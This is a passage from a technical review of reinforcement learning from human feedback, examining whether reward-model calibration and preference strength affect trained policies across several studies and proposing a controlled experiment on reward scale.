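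They also searched for strings that the larger model overvalued. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above average and was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Both models' errors therefore seem light-tailed, but the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of true utility, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

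## Experiments that compare reward calibration with the trained policy

Two recent studies measured how well reward scores matched observed success rates, then trained policies with those rewards. In both, the better-calibrated reward produced the better policy. The margin was wide in one study but could be due to chance in the other. The better-calibrated rewards also ranked answers better, so neither study isolates the effect of calibration.

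### Scores that predict success

In both studies, the reward was a model's estimate of the probability that a single answer is correct. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a language model to read the full record of a software agent's attempt to fix a bug and answer YES or NO to whether it succeeded. The reward was the probability of YES relative to NO. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, asked a judge model whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The reward was the judge's probability that the answer was correct.

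Such a reward is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Calibration of a Bradley-Terry reward model instead concerns the gaps between scores, so σ of a single score needn't predict anything. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied σ to single scores from a public reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The results implied a 90% success rate for answers that were correct 47% of the time.

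The gaps between rewards also differ in size from the gaps in log-odds. Two answers with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 are 0.09 apart as rewards, and two with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.10 apart. In log-odds, the first pair is 2.4 apart and the second only 0.4. If two answers are certain to be correct, a calibrated score gives them the same reward, even if nearly everyone prefers one of them. Results about these rewards therefore apply to preference strength only by analogy.

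### How calibration error enters the policy gradient

Shum and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect calibration to matter. Let $r$ be the score of an attempt, let $c$ be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $g$ be the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Training on the score moves the weights along the average of $r\,g$ over the policy's attempts, while training on true success would move them along the average of $c\,g$.

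They argue that these two averages are equal if the score is calibrated. If it isn't, the update contains an extra term, the average of $g$ multiplied by the score's calibration error. They conclude that a higher ECE means a larger distortion.

The first of these claims doesn't hold in general, because attempts with the same score can differ both in whether they succeeded and in the direction $g$. The full difference is

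$$\mathbb{E}[c\,g] - \mathbb{E}[r\,g] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[c \mid r] - r)\,g\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c,\, g \mid r)\big]$$

The first term on the right comes from calibration error. The second is the part of the ideal update lost when successes and failures get the same score. If a policy succeeds half the time and every attempt scores 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the expected update is zero because $g$ averages to zero over the policy's own attempts.

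A large calibration error can also be harmless. If every score from a calibrated model rises by 0.2, the ECE becomes 0.2 and the expected update stays the same. If every score is halved, the expected update is half as long but points in the same direction. The direction can change if the scores exaggerate some differences in success rate and shrink others, which is the same problem as uneven compression of reward gaps.

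Miscalibration can make the gradient estimate less variable, contrary to Shum and colleagues' claim that it always makes the estimate more variable. Halving every score, for example, divides the variance by four. It also shrinks the update, so the noise relative to the update's size doesn't change.

### Software agents trained with different reward models

Shum and colleagues began studying calibration after two of their early reward models, each trained on 20,000 attempts, gave very different results in RL. When used to pick the best of several attempts, the models raised the share of solved tasks by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But the policy trained with one improved steadily, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

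The reward model in the run that collapsed had about three times the calibration error of the stable run's model, with some scores too high and others too low. It was also worse at telling successes from failures. Its AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.095 lower. It was trained on a single dataset with four failures for every success, while the stable run's model was trained on several datasets with two successes for every failure. Any of these differences could explain the collapse.

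In their main comparison, the researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-30B-A3B using GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. One run used the finished SWE-RM model as its only reward. Another used a "poorly calibrated" model that was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt. The table shows how many tasks each policy solved on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SWE-RM as the reward | Poorly calibrated reward model |
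|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Live (Lite) | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 33.0% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | 18.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 31.3% | 15.0% |

These differences are large, but SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 attempts and the poorly calibrated model on 5,000. The poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUC, meaning it was worse at separating successes from failures. More data improved both calibration and AUC in these reward models, so comparing these two doesn't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of AUC.

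The best policy was trained with a reward that combines SWE-RM's score with the result of running software tests. It solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, while a policy trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. The combined reward adds 1 to the score if the tests pass, subtracts 0.5 if the attempt is unfinished, and otherwise equals the score. The scale of the scores matters in a reward like this even if training normalises the total, because halving the scores makes the test result count for more.

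Two other reward models in the same work come closer to separating calibration from ranking. Their training data had success-to-failure ratios of 1:2 and 1:8. On attempts by the same coding model, their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.736 and 0.738, but their calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.54. The worse-calibrated model was slightly better at picking the best of 32 attempts (70.6% solved, against 69.4%). Training a policy with each of these two would test calibration much better than comparing SWE-RM with a model trained on a twentieth of the data.

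### A decision model and a plain judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor kept more of the setup fixed. Their reward came from a "decision model" built by their employer, FuturixAI. It is a version of Qwen3.8-27B with an output layer trained to choose among named options. For comparison, they used the original Qwen model as a judge, giving it the same prompt and reading the probability it assigned to each option's letter.

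They averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the options. For each judge separately, they then fitted σ(a × log-odds + b) to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and fixed a and b before RL began.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers per run. The researchers checked every answer against the reference solution, so they could measure calibration on the policy's own output as that output changed during training. They tested the trained policies on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems.

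| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Plain judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Reference solutions | – | 76.9% |

The decision model had about half the calibration error, and its policy scored 1.3 points higher. The 95% interval for that difference is −0.5 to 3.1, and the researchers trained only one policy per reward. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint gave 74.85% and 73.90%, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be noise. The researchers make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

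They attribute the small difference to the 57% of groups in which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. The policy can learn little from either judge's scores in such groups, so a better reward could help only in the remaining 43%. In groups with exactly one right answer, the decision model scored that answer highest 59% of the time, and the plain judge did so 52% of the time.

This explanation is about ranking, and the decision model did rank answers slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.956 against the plain judge's 0.943. Halving the calibration error also needn't help much, because most of both judges' ECE came from scores that were too low on average, by 0.04 to 0.06 for the decision model and 0.09 to 0.13 for the plain judge. Training used Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score and so removes an underestimate shared by all eight answers.

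Underestimating mainly the correct answers narrows the gap between correct and incorrect ones, and under Dr. GRPO the narrower gap affects the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the plain judge undervalued correct answers about twice as much as the decision model did. In groups with one correct answer, the decision model gave that answer 47% more advantage than the plain judge did. The policy trained with the decision model therefore had a stronger signal as well as a better ranking, but it didn't become clearly more accurate.

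The policies did differ in answer length, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not show. The average on MATH500 rose from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the decision model and 1,049 with the reference solutions, but only to 856 with the plain judge.

In another run, the decision model was over-confident, and the gap between its average rewards for right and wrong answers was still small. The researchers trained a policy on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. The average predicted chance of success was 28%, but only 17% of answers were correct. Right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, while checking against the reference solutions gives a gap of 1. Part of the 0.41 was intentional, because this reward gave wrong answers partial credit for correct early steps. The policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, and one trained with the reference solutions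 scored 75.3%, a difference that is again within the noise.

A narrow gap between the scores of right and wrong answers doesn't prove that a judge is miscalibrated. A calibrated judge must give middling scores when it is uncertain, so its average gap is also below 1.

### Which benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Benchmark studies compare more reward models, but most use measures and training procedures that depend only on the order of the responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did include a calibration measure based on reward gaps. They made ten reward models from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each model in turn served as the gold model, which stood in for people, and the other nine were used as imperfect substitutes for it.

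For each pair, the researchers trained one policy on the substitute and another on the gold model, with identical settings. They divided the substitute policy's gain in gold score by the gain of the policy trained on the gold model, so a lower ratio means the substitute's errors reduced the gain more. Using five responses to each prompt, they then tested which properties of a reward model predict this ratio.

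| Measure | Affected by halving every gap? | Rank correlation with the outcome, best-of-N | Rank correlation with the outcome, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation with gold scores | No | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation with gold scores | No | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| ECE | Yes | 0.17 | 0.06 |

ECE, the only measure in the table that depends on the overall size of the reward gaps, was by far the worst predictor. But this experiment was unlikely to reveal an effect of scale, because scale doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so uniform compression couldn't change their optimum. The researchers also repeated the PPO runs with penalties of up to 0.1, but examined only accuracy in those runs.

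This version of ECE doesn't measure preference strength, either. It treats the response with the higher gold score as certain to be preferred, however small the difference in scores. An accurate reward model therefore counts as under-confident, and tripling the score differences between responses in an exact copy of the gold model would improve its ECE.

Pearson correlation is more informative than rank correlation about uneven compression, because it depends on the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. It predicted the outcome about as well as rank correlation, so including relative size added almost nothing to the prediction in this experiment. Wen and colleagues computed it separately for each prompt and then averaged the results, so it can't detect a reward model whose gaps are too small on some prompts and correct on others.

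Reward models with similar accuracy could also lead to quite different results. Something besides accuracy therefore affects the results, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is gap size.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, scored them with nine public reward models, and used each reward model's scores to train a copy of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on responses from the nine copies and three unmodified models. The best copy scored 1216 on the site's Elo-like scale and the worst scored 1172, slightly below the original model's 1178.

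The researchers compared these results with scores on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The benchmark measures accuracy on individual human votes, and it also pools the reward model's preferences to rank 20 language models. Two measures of that ranking, separability and confidence agreement, are meant to capture uncertainty and over-confidence. Accuracy predicted the results best. Separability and confidence agreement had some predictive value, and rank correlation had almost none.

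The confidence measures concern differences between language models, so they don't show whether a reward gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% win rate. The size of the gap also couldn't have affected the DPO runs. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues took the top-scoring response as the winner and the response at a randomly chosen rank as the loser, with the same ranks for every reward model. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 0.1 would have produced the same training pairs and so the same policy.

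The sample is also only nine reward models. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes, but with so few models the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model than DPO does.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling. For PPO, they call the benchmark a helpful signal but warn that the highest-scoring reward model may not train the best policy. Results could get significantly worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. A benchmark score that ignores the policy can't reflect this, whether it measures accuracy or calibration. Razin and colleagues likewise found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another.

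Most of RewardBench 2 tests accuracy, but its ties category also uses the size of the gaps between scores. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers between 3 and 4 and the best incorrect answer 1. The gap between the lowest correct score and the best incorrect one is 2, and the spread among correct scores is 1, so the model passes the test. If every score is halved, the gap is 1 and the spread is 0.5, and the model still passes. The test can therefore detect some kinds of uneven compression but not uniform compression.

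### An experiment that would isolate the effect

In none of these studies did researchers multiply one reward model's score gaps by a constant, keep everything else fixed and have people judge the resulting policies. Kim and Barke scaled the reward this way, but they used a policy with 120 parameters and an artificial task. Razin and colleagues shrank ArmoRM's scores on only half the prompts and used ArmoRM rather than people to judge the policies.

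Agnihotri and Kapoor could have tested the effect of reward scale with a small change to their setup. Their calibration formula multiplied the plain judge's log-odds by 0.72, so a second run with the original log-odds would have used the same judge at a different scale and kept its scores in the same order.

A clean experiment would start from a reward model with a known compression factor. Researchers could collect about ten human judgements on each of several hundred pairs of the policy's own responses to the training prompts, fit a temperature to them, and rescale the scores so that the gaps are right on average. Using the policy's own responses to those prompts matters because a fit may not carry over to other material. Agnihotri and Kapoor's fit, learned on mathematics, raised the plain judge's calibration error in all four other domains they tested, including from 0.20 to 0.30 on instruction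 following.

The researchers would then train policies with RLOO on raw scores, without normalising them, and vary only the gaps and β.

| Reward gaps | β | Predicted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | Baseline |
| Halved | 0.1 | Closer to the reference policy than the baseline |
| Halved | 0.05 | Same as the baseline |
| Correct | 0.2 | Same as with halved gaps and a β of 0.1 |
| Large gaps shrunk most, order kept | Several values | Different from the baseline at every β |

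The values of β are examples, but they should keep the optimisation pressure on typical pairs to a few units, where compression matters most. The runs would have to continue until the policies stopped changing, and each row would need several random seeds.

Two GRPO runs, one with correct reward gaps and one with every gap halved, would serve as a control, because GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards. If the two trained policies differed by more than random variation, something other than gap size would have changed between the runs.

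The experiments in the first four rows mainly test whether the behaviour of real training code matches the mathematical predictions. The last row covers a more open question: how much uneven compression harms the responses that people read. For a fair comparison, the researchers would find the best β separately for the correct gaps and the unevenly compressed ones. Any remaining shortfall then couldn't come from too much or too little optimisation.

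Raters would compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which. Detecting a 53% win rate with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 2,200 comparisons for each pair of policies, and more if many share a prompt. That is feasible, since Frick and colleagues collected more than five times as many votes in six days.

The researchers should also record each policy's KL divergence and traits such as answer length and how often it refuses or adds disclaimers, since compression could change these without changing the win rate. Raters should mark seriously harmful answers separately, because a win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer was.

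## Experiments that put preference strength back into training

If losing preference strength harms the policy, restoring it should improve the policy. Developers can rescale the scores of a trained reward model, ask raters how strongly they prefer their choice, or infer strength from signs such as how quickly a rater decided. Most experiments with these methods evaluate the reward model without going on to train a policy.

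### Correcting the temperature

The simplest remedy, which requires no new training, is to divide every score by the temperature T that best fits held-out comparisons. This restores the gaps between scores if they have all shrunk by the same factor.

In RL with a KL penalty, dividing the scores by T gives the same optimal policy as leaving them alone and multiplying β by T. The correction is still convenient because it puts every reward model's scores in units of log-odds, so a β that worked with one reward model is a better first guess for the next. If training whitens the scores or uses GRPO, the correction has no effect, because both cancel the scale.

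Neither a single temperature nor a single β can undo uneven compression. A more elaborate method would have to outperform the ordinary loss with a well-tuned β to show that it recovers more than the overall scale.

### One pair under three losses

Graded ratings make it possible to treat each pair differently. Raters mark the response they choose as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and the loss uses the rating in one of two ways. A margin loss subtracts a number $m$ from the winner's lead Δ, and a weighted loss multiplies the whole loss by a number $w$:

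$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose a rater calls a response "better", a rating for which $m$ and $w$ are both 2. The "push" in the table is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly training widens the gap.

| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 3 | Final gap if 88% of raters choose this response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
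| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Margin of 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| Weight of 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 2.0 |

With a margin of 2, the margin loss at a gap of 3 equals the plain loss at a gap of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset twice. The pair then counts for more when the network must compromise between pairs, but the best gap for that pair alone stays the same.

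The last column assumes that the 12% who choose the other response also call it "better". The true gap is 2, but the margin loss overshoots it enough that the reward model predicts a 98% win rate.

The weighted loss can overshoot too. If the majority say "much better", with a weight of 3, and the minority say "slightly better", with a weight of 1, the loss triples the odds and the final gap is 3.1. That gap might be a fairer measure of how much people care, but it no longer predicts how often they choose the response. Either loss could cancel some compression, but the developer picks $m$ and $w$ without knowing how much compression there is.

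### Graded ratings at Meta and Nvidia

Meta's researchers used a margin loss for the reward models of Llama 2 in 2023. Raters had four options, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better or unsure". The researchers tried two sets of margins, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Both raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point, with most of the gain on the clearest pairs. The larger margins also pushed scores towards the ends of the scale. The researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to this shift and suggested more work on reward calibration.

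Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as they collected more data. This makes sense if the margin mostly made up for a shortage of comparisons. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn which preferences are strong from how consistently people choose.

However, the decision is weak evidence about whether gap size matters to a policy. Llama 3's developers used the reward model to pick the best of several sampled responses, then trained the policy with DPO on preference pairs. Neither step depends on the size of the reward gaps. Llama 2's developers used PPO, but they whitened the scores first, which would have removed a uniform increase in the gaps.

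*HelpSteer2-Preference*, an Nvidia paper published at ICLR 2025, compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same graded comparisons. The weighted loss, which the paper calls scaled Bradley-Terry, produced the most accurate reward models on RewardBench, by roughly a point. The researchers also trained policies, but they compared training algorithms, including DPO and PPO, rather than the three losses, so their results don't show whether the weighted loss improved the policy.

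The weighted loss performed best, and it is the only one that uses the ratings without directly training for larger reward gaps, so its gain more likely comes from reducing the influence of wrong labels than from learning gap size. Suppose half the pairs are rated "slightly better" and 30% of their labels are wrong, while the other half are rated "much better" and 5% are wrong. The plain loss learns from data with 17.5% errors. Weighting the two groups 1 and 3, respectively, reduces the effective error share to about 11%. The reward model would then rank responses better even if gap size didn't matter.

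### Strength estimated by an ensemble

Many datasets contain no ratings. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated preference strength from the choices alone. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and used the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses as the measure of strength.

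The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with an average near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages.

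The average gap is thus good at finding doubtful labels, at least by GPT-4's standard, but less useful for correcting compression. All ten models were trained on the same labels with the same loss, so they share any compression that the labels or loss caused, and averaging removes only the differences between runs. Also, not all of the gaps look small. In one example, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the refusal scores 9.16 points higher than the other response, which implies that it would be preferred about 9,500 times as often.

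Wang and colleagues used the estimates to flip labels that were probably wrong, to soften the targets, and to set a margin for each pair equal to its average gap. (The printed formula subtracts the margin outside the log-sigmoid, where it couldn't affect training. They presumably meant to put it inside.)

On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the plain loss soon fell to almost zero on the training data while the validation loss rose. Adding the margin to widen the reward gaps brought only minor improvements, which the researchers attribute to the gaps already being large. Softening the targets to limit the gaps improved the reward model significantly.

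The researchers report that reward models trained with their methods made RL more stable and significantly improved the final policy. But flipping a wrong label changes which response gets the higher score, so better ranking alone could produce these results, even without more accurate score gaps.

### Ranking comparisons instead of measuring strength

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, needs only a ranking of preferences by strength, not a numerical strength for each. Response time is one possible clue to strength, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is clear. But it also depends on the rater and the length of the text, so the method sorts comparisons into strata, such as all those by one rater, and ranks them only within each stratum.

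Suppose a stratum contains $k$ comparisons, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest, and $\Delta_j$ is the winner's lead in comparison $j$. The loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{\Delta_i}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model applied to comparisons instead of responses. The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last and so keeps every winner ahead of its loser. When the stratum has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss.

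If a reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser in each of two comparisons, the plain loss widens both gaps, with a gradient of magnitude 0.27 on each. ResponseRank widens the gap for the stronger preference, with magnitude 0.58, and narrows the gap for the weaker one, with magnitude 0.15.

This corrects the relative size of the gaps, but it doesn't tie them to log-odds. If one comparison always ranks above another, the loss keeps falling as the difference between their gaps grows, whatever the true win rate. A reward model trained this way could therefore be over-confident or under-confident.

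The researchers measure success with a new metric, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs. The PDC can't detect uniform compression, because dividing every predicted gap by four leaves it unchanged. It does detect the uneven compression caused by 10% label errors, which lowers it from 1 to about 0.92 for true gaps of 1, 3 and 6.

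The researchers consider this insensitivity to scale an advantage, because rescaling all rewards doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. However, rescaling does change the optimal policy when there is a KL penalty.

### Simulated and real raters

In simulations, the true gaps are known. Each run had 50 training comparisons, divided among five groups of raters with different speeds, and the researchers repeated it 100 times with new data. In the first setting below, raters always chose the better item, and their response times depended only on the gap and their group's speed. In the other two, about 8% of choices were wrong and the times were noisy. The drift-diffusion setting uses a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold.

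| Simulated raters | PDC, plain loss | PDC, ResponseRank | PDC, ResponseRank with shuffled times | Accuracy, plain loss | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Random choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

The plain loss reached a PDC of about 0.5 without any information about strength, so a network can learn much about relative gap sizes from single choices. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank worse than the plain loss, which means the improvement came from the times and not from the new formula. Ranking all the raters together also did worse than the plain loss, because it treated differences in raters' speed as differences in preference strength.

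To test real preferences, the researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Four annotators had judged each pair, and the researchers used one of those judgements, picked at random, as the training label. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2 over 30 runs.

| Source of the strength ranking | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6% |
| Random | 47.7% |
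| Response time | 47.2% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time was no better than a random ranking. Within one annotator's work, it had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement and 0.47 with text length. The recorded times also included time spent explaining and grading each choice. Stated strength had only two levels, "slight" and "clear", and its gain of 0.6 points was well within the noise.

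Agreement helped most, but it added new information, because the agreement score used four people's choices for each pair while the plain model was trained on only one person's. A pair the annotators disagreed on is also more likely to have a misleading label, and ranking it low limits the damage from that label.

One control addresses part of this by giving the plain loss the same agreement scores as soft targets. This raised the score by only 0.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, so the extra information was not enough by itself. But the conversion to soft targets treats a slight preference as half a vote, so a response that all four annotators slightly prefer gets a target of 75%, equivalent to a reward gap of 1.1. The soft targets may have understated some unanimous preferences, which makes the control less convincing.

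The ranking loss also reduces overfitting. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the plain loss scored 74.2% after two passes over the data and 70.9% after three. ResponseRank with random strengths, which carry no information, scored 72.2% after three. Regularisation therefore accounts for part of any gain over the three-pass baseline on these pairs.

The gains on RewardBench 2 came mainly in safety, mathematics and ties. The ties category depends on relative gap size, so the gain there is the best sign that agreement improved the gaps and not only the order. The researchers didn't train any language-model policies with these reward models.

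### Control tasks

They trained policies on four simulated control tasks. Three involved moving a simulated body, and the fourth, merge-v0, involved driving a car where two roads merge. The strength signal was the true difference in return between two short stretches of behaviour, a much better signal than any human rater could give. They then used PPO to train a policy on each reward model. The table shows averages over five runs without added noise, with 95% intervals for the final reward.

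| Task | Accuracy, plain loss | Accuracy, ResponseRank | Final reward, plain loss | Final reward, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5084 ± 862 | 5345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2532 ± 792 | 2364 ± 1643 |
| merge-v0 | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

On Walker2d, the more accurate reward model produced a slightly worse policy on average. When the researchers also added noise to the rewards used to generate the labels, the ResponseRank policies did slightly better at the lowest noise level. At the two highest noise levels, ResponseRank's reward models were still marginally more accurate, but their policies earned about a third less reward. That loss may be due to chance because the intervals are so wide, but better accuracy clearly didn't carry over to the policy.

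In the driving task, the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate, but the policies trained with ResponseRank earned more reward at all four noise levels. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that ResponseRank gave the policy a better-shaped reward. A driving policy is trained to maximize total reward over many steps, so the relative sizes of the differences in reward can determine which course of action is best, even when it is clear which of any two stretches of driving is better.

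This experiment comes closest of those here to improving the gaps while keeping the ranking fixed, and its results favour the view that relative gap size matters. It doesn't test uniform compression, because these policies had no KL penalty towards a reference policy. The intervals for the two methods also touch or overlap at every noise level.

### Raters who use the scale differently

One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the same goes for scores out of 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has finished training. The method assumes that rater $j$ turns the reward model's score $r$ into a rating by

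$$\text{rating} = a_j\, r + b_j + \text{noise}$$

The slope $a_j$ is the number of rating points the rater adds for each extra point of reward, and the offset $b_j$ reflects how generous the rater is. A rater with a small slope gives ratings that all fall within a narrow band.

Some raters provide only a few ratings, so a line fitted to those ratings alone is unreliable. Empirical-Bayes shrinkage pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average across raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate follows the same formula as the shrinkage of a noisy gap. For example, if the average slope is 10, the slope fitted to a rater's own ratings is 20, and the variance of true slopes across raters equals the error variance of that estimate, the method uses 15.

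Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset of 0-to-100 ratings from 1,394 people. The typical error in predicting a new rating fell from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3 points with both offsets and slopes corrected, a reduction of 8.6%. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Most of the improvement is therefore unrelated to preference strength, because an offset shifts the scores of both responses equally and doesn't change the gap between them.

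Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, as it must when a rater's slope is positive. The average logistic loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the loss on the median pair hardly changed. On MultiPref, where annotators compared responses and graded the strength of their preferences, the method reduced the prediction error by only 0.5%.

Raj reports one experiment with PPO, in a single sentence. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence reached 1, while the corrected reward held up, and a judge scored the corrected version 2.16 points higher. How much this tells us about preference strength depends on how the slopes entered the reward. Averaging the corrected scores over all raters gives

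$$\bar a\, r + \bar b$$

which is the original reward with a new scale and a constant added, so at the optimum it amounts to a new β. Using the slope of whoever wrote each prompt would instead change the balance between prompts, which no single β can do. A run with the uncorrected reward and a retuned β would help to separate these possibilities.

In a second experiment, Raj used corrected rewards to relabel the preference pairs and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model, in one run, and by 12.9 points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs. This accuracy measures how well the policy's implicit reward ranks existing responses, not the quality of what the policy writes. The correction may not have caused the gain. If both rewards in a pair are corrected with the same rater's line and its slope is positive,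 the correction doesn't change which response has the higher reward, so relabelling with the original reward model would have produced the same training data.
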